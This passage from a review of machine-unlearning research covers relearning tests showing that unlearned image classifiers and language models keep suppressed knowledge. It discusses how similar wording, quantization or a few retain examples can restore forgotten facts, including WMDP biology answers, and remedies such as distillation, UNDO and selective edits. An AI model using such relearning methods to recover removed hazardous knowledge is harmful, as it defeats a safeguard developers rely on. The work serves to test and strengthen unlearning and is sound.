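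The oracle's accuracy hardly changed when it went through the same training. The retained pictures alone therefore can't have taught the right answers, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept some information from the forgotten pictures. The methods that failed included random labelling and SCRUB, which are output-based, and circuit breakers, which is representation-based. The results were similar when the forget set contained atypical pictures from all ten classes.

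This makes retain training look less helpful than it did in Samanta and colleagues' toy network, where the suppressed feature was independent of everything the network had to keep. Real pictures share edges, colours and shapes, so training on some of them may restore features that others need. Recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues used new pictures instead of the retain set, which suggests that repeating the original training data helps restore the old state.

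The result does not carry over easily to indirectly learned knowledge, because a classifier learns atypical pictures mainly from their own labels, with little help from other pictures. Typical aeroplanes are a better parallel for facts that a model can infer. The oracle classified typical aeroplanes almost perfectly before any relearning, so the test could not distinguish the oracle from an unlearned model.

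To find out why some methods resist relearning better than others, Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far each had moved the weights:

$$d=\|\theta_{\text{unl}}-\theta_{\text{orig}}\|_2,$$

where $\theta_{\text{orig}}$ and $\theta_{\text{unl}}$ are the weights before and after unlearning. The methods that failed most clearly had moved them very little, and those that moved them further generally resisted better.

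A second measure used mixtures of the two sets of weights, $(1-t)\theta_{\text{orig}}+t\,\theta_{\text{unl}}$, for $t$ between 0 and 1. Mixtures of the original model and the oracle performed badly, even though both models worked well on their own. Mixtures of the original model and the one unlearned with SCRUB performed well at every value of $t$, which suggests that SCRUB had stayed close to the original solution. Of the two measures, distance better predicted resistance to relearning.

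Distance can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling neighbouring layers of a ReLU network can move the weights a long way without removing any knowledge. But a small distance is a warning sign, and it may also explain why earlier work found that quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, can bring back knowledge that a language model had unlearned. If unlearning has moved each weight only slightly, rounding may undo many of these changes. Siddiqui and colleagues found no such recovery in their much smaller image classifiers.

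### Why similar wording can bring an answer back

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that language models recovered forgotten facts more easily after training on text with similar wording than after training on text about the same subject. They made a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tested it on questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. For example, one question asks about an author born in Kuwait City in 1956, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

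The researchers compared two kinds of further training. One used other questions about the same authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other used questions that asked for the full names of different authors, such as one born in Taipei. To measure how similar the wording of two texts was, they used

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, and $|s|$ is a text's length. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the name questions about other authors, but only 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

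After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other questions about the same authors brought back no names, but training on name questions about different authors brought back the suppressed names within a few steps. Training on name questions was also the more effective of the two after NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other two methods but was more vulnerable to relearning.

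The extra training probably didn't teach the model these answers. A question about an author from Taipei doesn't reveal the name of an invented author from Kuwait City, and Yoon and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact full name. The names must therefore have survived unlearning in some form.

However, the comparison changes the direction of the questions as well as their wording. The test questions and the name questions about other authors give a birthplace and ask for a name, while the question about Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace gives the name and asks for the city. A model that can get from a name to a city can't necessarily get from the city to the name, so some of the difference may come from direction instead of wording.

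The explanation that Yoon and colleagues give is that unlearning acts more on the standard phrases in an answer than on the name itself. They measured this with the ratio

$$\frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}},$$

where $L_{\text{template}}$ is the average loss on phrases such as "The full name of the author is" and $L_{\text{keyword}}$ is the average loss on the name. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the phrases were becoming improbable faster than the names. Training on the same kind of question about other people then restored the phrases, and the names came back with them. Yoon and colleagues also found that the forgotten questions and the similarly worded ones produced more closely aligned gradients, so training on one moved the weights in much the same direction as training on the other.

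Yoon and colleagues also re-examined BLUR, an earlier benchmark in which recovery had been attributed to the topic of the retraining text. In BLUR, the model was trained for one pass through each dataset, so it took more steps on larger datasets. Once Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of steps for each dataset and took the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In one test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text brought answers back about as well as text about Harry Potter did. This suggests that some suppression is so fragile that almost any further training weakens it. The test is weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because all three of BLUR's Harry Potter datasets were about equally similar to the questions, with scores between 0.17 and 0.19.

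Indirectly learned facts may be especially prone to this problem because the developer has to write the forget set from scratch, perhaps as a few questions such as "Where does the cousin live?" Unlearning could then mainly change how the model responds to that wording, without removing what it learned from the letters. Later training on where other people live might make the model answer "Lisbon" again, even if none of the training data mentions the cousin.

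A simple remedy is to vary the wording of the forget set. When Yoon and colleagues unlearned paraphrases written by GPT-4o, the loss ratio settled near 1, and after 50 unlearning steps the names no longer returned. Forgetting also took fewer steps and did less damage. On the retain set, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.41, compared with 0.10 for the original wording. Wu and colleagues found that facts learned from several paraphrases are harder to unlearn, but the two results are compatible because Wu's paraphrases were in the training text, not in the forget set.

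### When the test teaches the answer

The extra training in a relearning test might teach the model the answers instead of revealing what it had kept. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this on Phi-1.5, a model released before the fictional TOFU authors were invented. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly, even though it had no earlier knowledge of these facts to recover.

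The paper treats the questions as if they were about different people, but there are ten for each author. Unless the researchers kept each author's questions together, some of the test questions were about people the model had just read about. The model could then have inferred some answers, for instance by guessing an author's native language from a birthplace. It may also have learned what kind of option tends to be correct in GPT-written questions. If either happened, a rise in accuracy after relearning is not enough to show that unlearning failed.

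The best control is to give an oracle the same extra training. If $A_{\text{unl}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ are the two models' accuracies afterwards, the evidence that knowledge survived is

$$A_{\text{unl}}-A_{\text{oracle}},$$

not the rise in the unlearned model's own accuracy. Lee and colleagues and Siddiqui and colleagues both made this comparison, so the objection does not undermine their main results. Both models must also get the same choice of learning rates, because otherwise the unlearned model might relearn faster only because its training suited it better.

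When researchers can't train an oracle, they can test facts that are independent of the extra training, such as random birthdays. Indirectly learned facts are much less suitable because they can be inferred from other facts. If the extra training includes the cousin's letters, even an oracle can learn from them where she lives, whether or not the word "Lisbon" is left out.

The objection is weaker when there is very little extra training. Feng and colleagues cite a result by Łucki and colleagues, who trained a model that had undergone RMU on a handful of retain-set examples. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. So few examples could hardly have taught it the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, but they could have restored its general ability to answer multiple-choice questions, so the format of the test also matters.

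To examine this, Feng and colleagues scored the same questions both by the most probable letter (A, B, C or D) and by the option whose full text had the highest average log-probability per token. Relearning tended to restore the original accuracy when they scored letters, but not when they scored the text, especially after NPO. A model that can pick the right letter evidently has some information about the answer, but it may not be able to write the answer out. Relearning also took fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data, which fits what Yoon and colleagues found about wording.

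Feng and colleagues also propose a limit on how much information a test may add, and illustrate it with optimized prompts. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about $100\log_2 32{,}000\approx1{,}500$ bits. Writing down the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes $1{,}300\times2\times0.55=1{,}430$ bits, so the string could in principle contain all of those answers. The calculation doesn't show that the string does contain them, particularly if its designers used only a few of the questions to create it. Nor can such a calculation show whether relearning supplied the answers, because millions of training tokens can carry far more information than the answers to any test.

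### Remedies that change more of the weights

If the original weights are the problem, the most thorough remedy is to discard them. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning to a model, targeting either Korean or multiplication and division. They then used distillation, training a new network with random starting weights to imitate the unlearned model. The new network relearned the targeted material much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the original training data, whereas filtering would have required labels for all of it. However, distillation took as many training steps as the original pretraining.

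The student's resistance to relearning depends on how well unlearning suppresses the knowledge in the teacher's outputs. In the arithmetic setting, a teacher unlearned with maximum entropy kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. With RMU, the figures were 62% and 6.8%, and the student was less resistant to relearning. In a small informal experiment, a student easily relearned how to tell stories involving trees, even though its teacher had unlearned it. A teacher's probabilities can leak information that its chosen words do not, so a fresh network trained on those probabilities could also pick up an indirectly learned fact.

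A cheaper version only partly destroys the old weights. Lee and colleagues call it UNDO, for unlearn, noise, distil on outputs. After unlearning, they compute

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is a set of random weights like those at the start of training. The constant $\alpha$ determines how much of the old model they discard, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains noise at 6% of the usual starting scale. The damaged model then trains to match the unlearned one until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on the retain set, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

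Greater damage made the model more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took more compute. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of an oracle while using 60–80% of the compute needed to train one. Closing half the gap between ordinary unlearning and the oracle took roughly 30% of that compute. In the language setting, even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably, but in the arithmetic setting the gains became meaningful only at about 0.55. The noise mattered less than the shrinking, and setting $\beta$ to zero could also work.

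The results were weaker on WMDP, where the researchers used Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion weights. UNDO made both maximum entropy and RMU more resistant to relearning, but its trade-off between resistance and general ability was no better than that of several other methods. With $\alpha=0.25$, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%. It fell to 37% with $\alpha=0.35$ and to 25%, the level of guessing, with $\alpha=0.6$.

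Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair. They had only 300 million tokens for distillation, 0.015% of the number used to pretrain Gemma. In the small models, repairing the damage at $\alpha=0.6$ had taken 20–35% of the pretraining data. A company with more computing power and the original data might do better, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

Siddiqui and colleagues tried similar remedies, without distillation, on image classifiers. One method added random noise to every weight and then trained on the retain set. Another trained on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning far better than the methods that acted only on outputs or activations, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

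*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) replaces the weights more gradually. It repeatedly mixes the current weights with random ones, so after enough rounds they resemble those of an untrained network. If each round keeps a share $1-\alpha$ of the current weights, a share $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the original weights remains after $n$ rounds, or about 35% after ten rounds with $\alpha=0.1$. In informal trials of UNDO, by contrast, adding all the noise at once made the later distillation faster.

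### Whether lasting removal can be cheap

Bruce W. Lee, first author on the distillation paper, has argued that lasting removal with little compute may be impossible in ordinary networks. Training produces weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many abilities. No separate part of the network holds Korean or multiplication, so removing either means rebuilding much of what supports it, which takes more compute the more has to change. He accepts that suppression may be enough where the risk is low, but expects it to fail against someone determined to retrain the model.

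Researchers who work on more selective edits are more optimistic. The paper introducing one such method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), argues that ordinary unlearning changes representations that are too general, and that unlearning lasts if it doesn't disrupt the rest of the model. Before applying each update, CIR removes from it the directions that are common in the model's activations and gradients.

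A single layer shows why this should do little damage. If a layer multiplies its input activations $h$ by a matrix $W$, the gradient for one token has the form $g\,h^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient at the layer's output. Let $P$ and $Q$ be matrices that pick out the common directions in the activations and gradients. The selective update is proportional to

$$\Delta W\propto\big((I-Q)g\big)\big((I-P)h\big)^\top.$$

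If ordinary text produces activations $h'$ that lie entirely within the common directions, then $\Delta W\,h'=0$, and the edit does not change the layer's output for that text. In a real model the separation is only approximate, but the edit can still be much more precise than adding noise to every weight.

The oracle-matching experiment does not rule out such edits. It shows that gradient descent on outputs can reach the right outputs while leaving useful structure behind, but it does not show that every low-compute change to the weights must do so. The random birthdays are a counterexample to any general claim that knowledge can't be removed with little compute, at least for shallow facts that nothing else depends on. Lee's argument is more convincing for an ability like Korean, which took up half of the model's training, than for a single fact.

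Low disruption doesn't prove removal either, because an edit that only hides an answer can also leave everything else untouched. Changing only the readout in the two-weight example is one such edit. To show that a selective method removed a fact, researchers would have to show that the edited model relearns the fact no faster than an oracle does.

Either side of this dispute could be right about indirectly learned facts, depending on how the model stores them. If fine-tuning only added a link from City 50337 to an existing concept of Paris, that link may be specific enough for a selective edit to remove. The cousin's city could be harder to remove if the model stores it in features that also help to predict her tram rides, her meals and her time zone, because those features may be among the common directions that the edit is designed to protect. The edit could then stop the model from naming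 Lisbon without removing the features it uses to infer where she lives.
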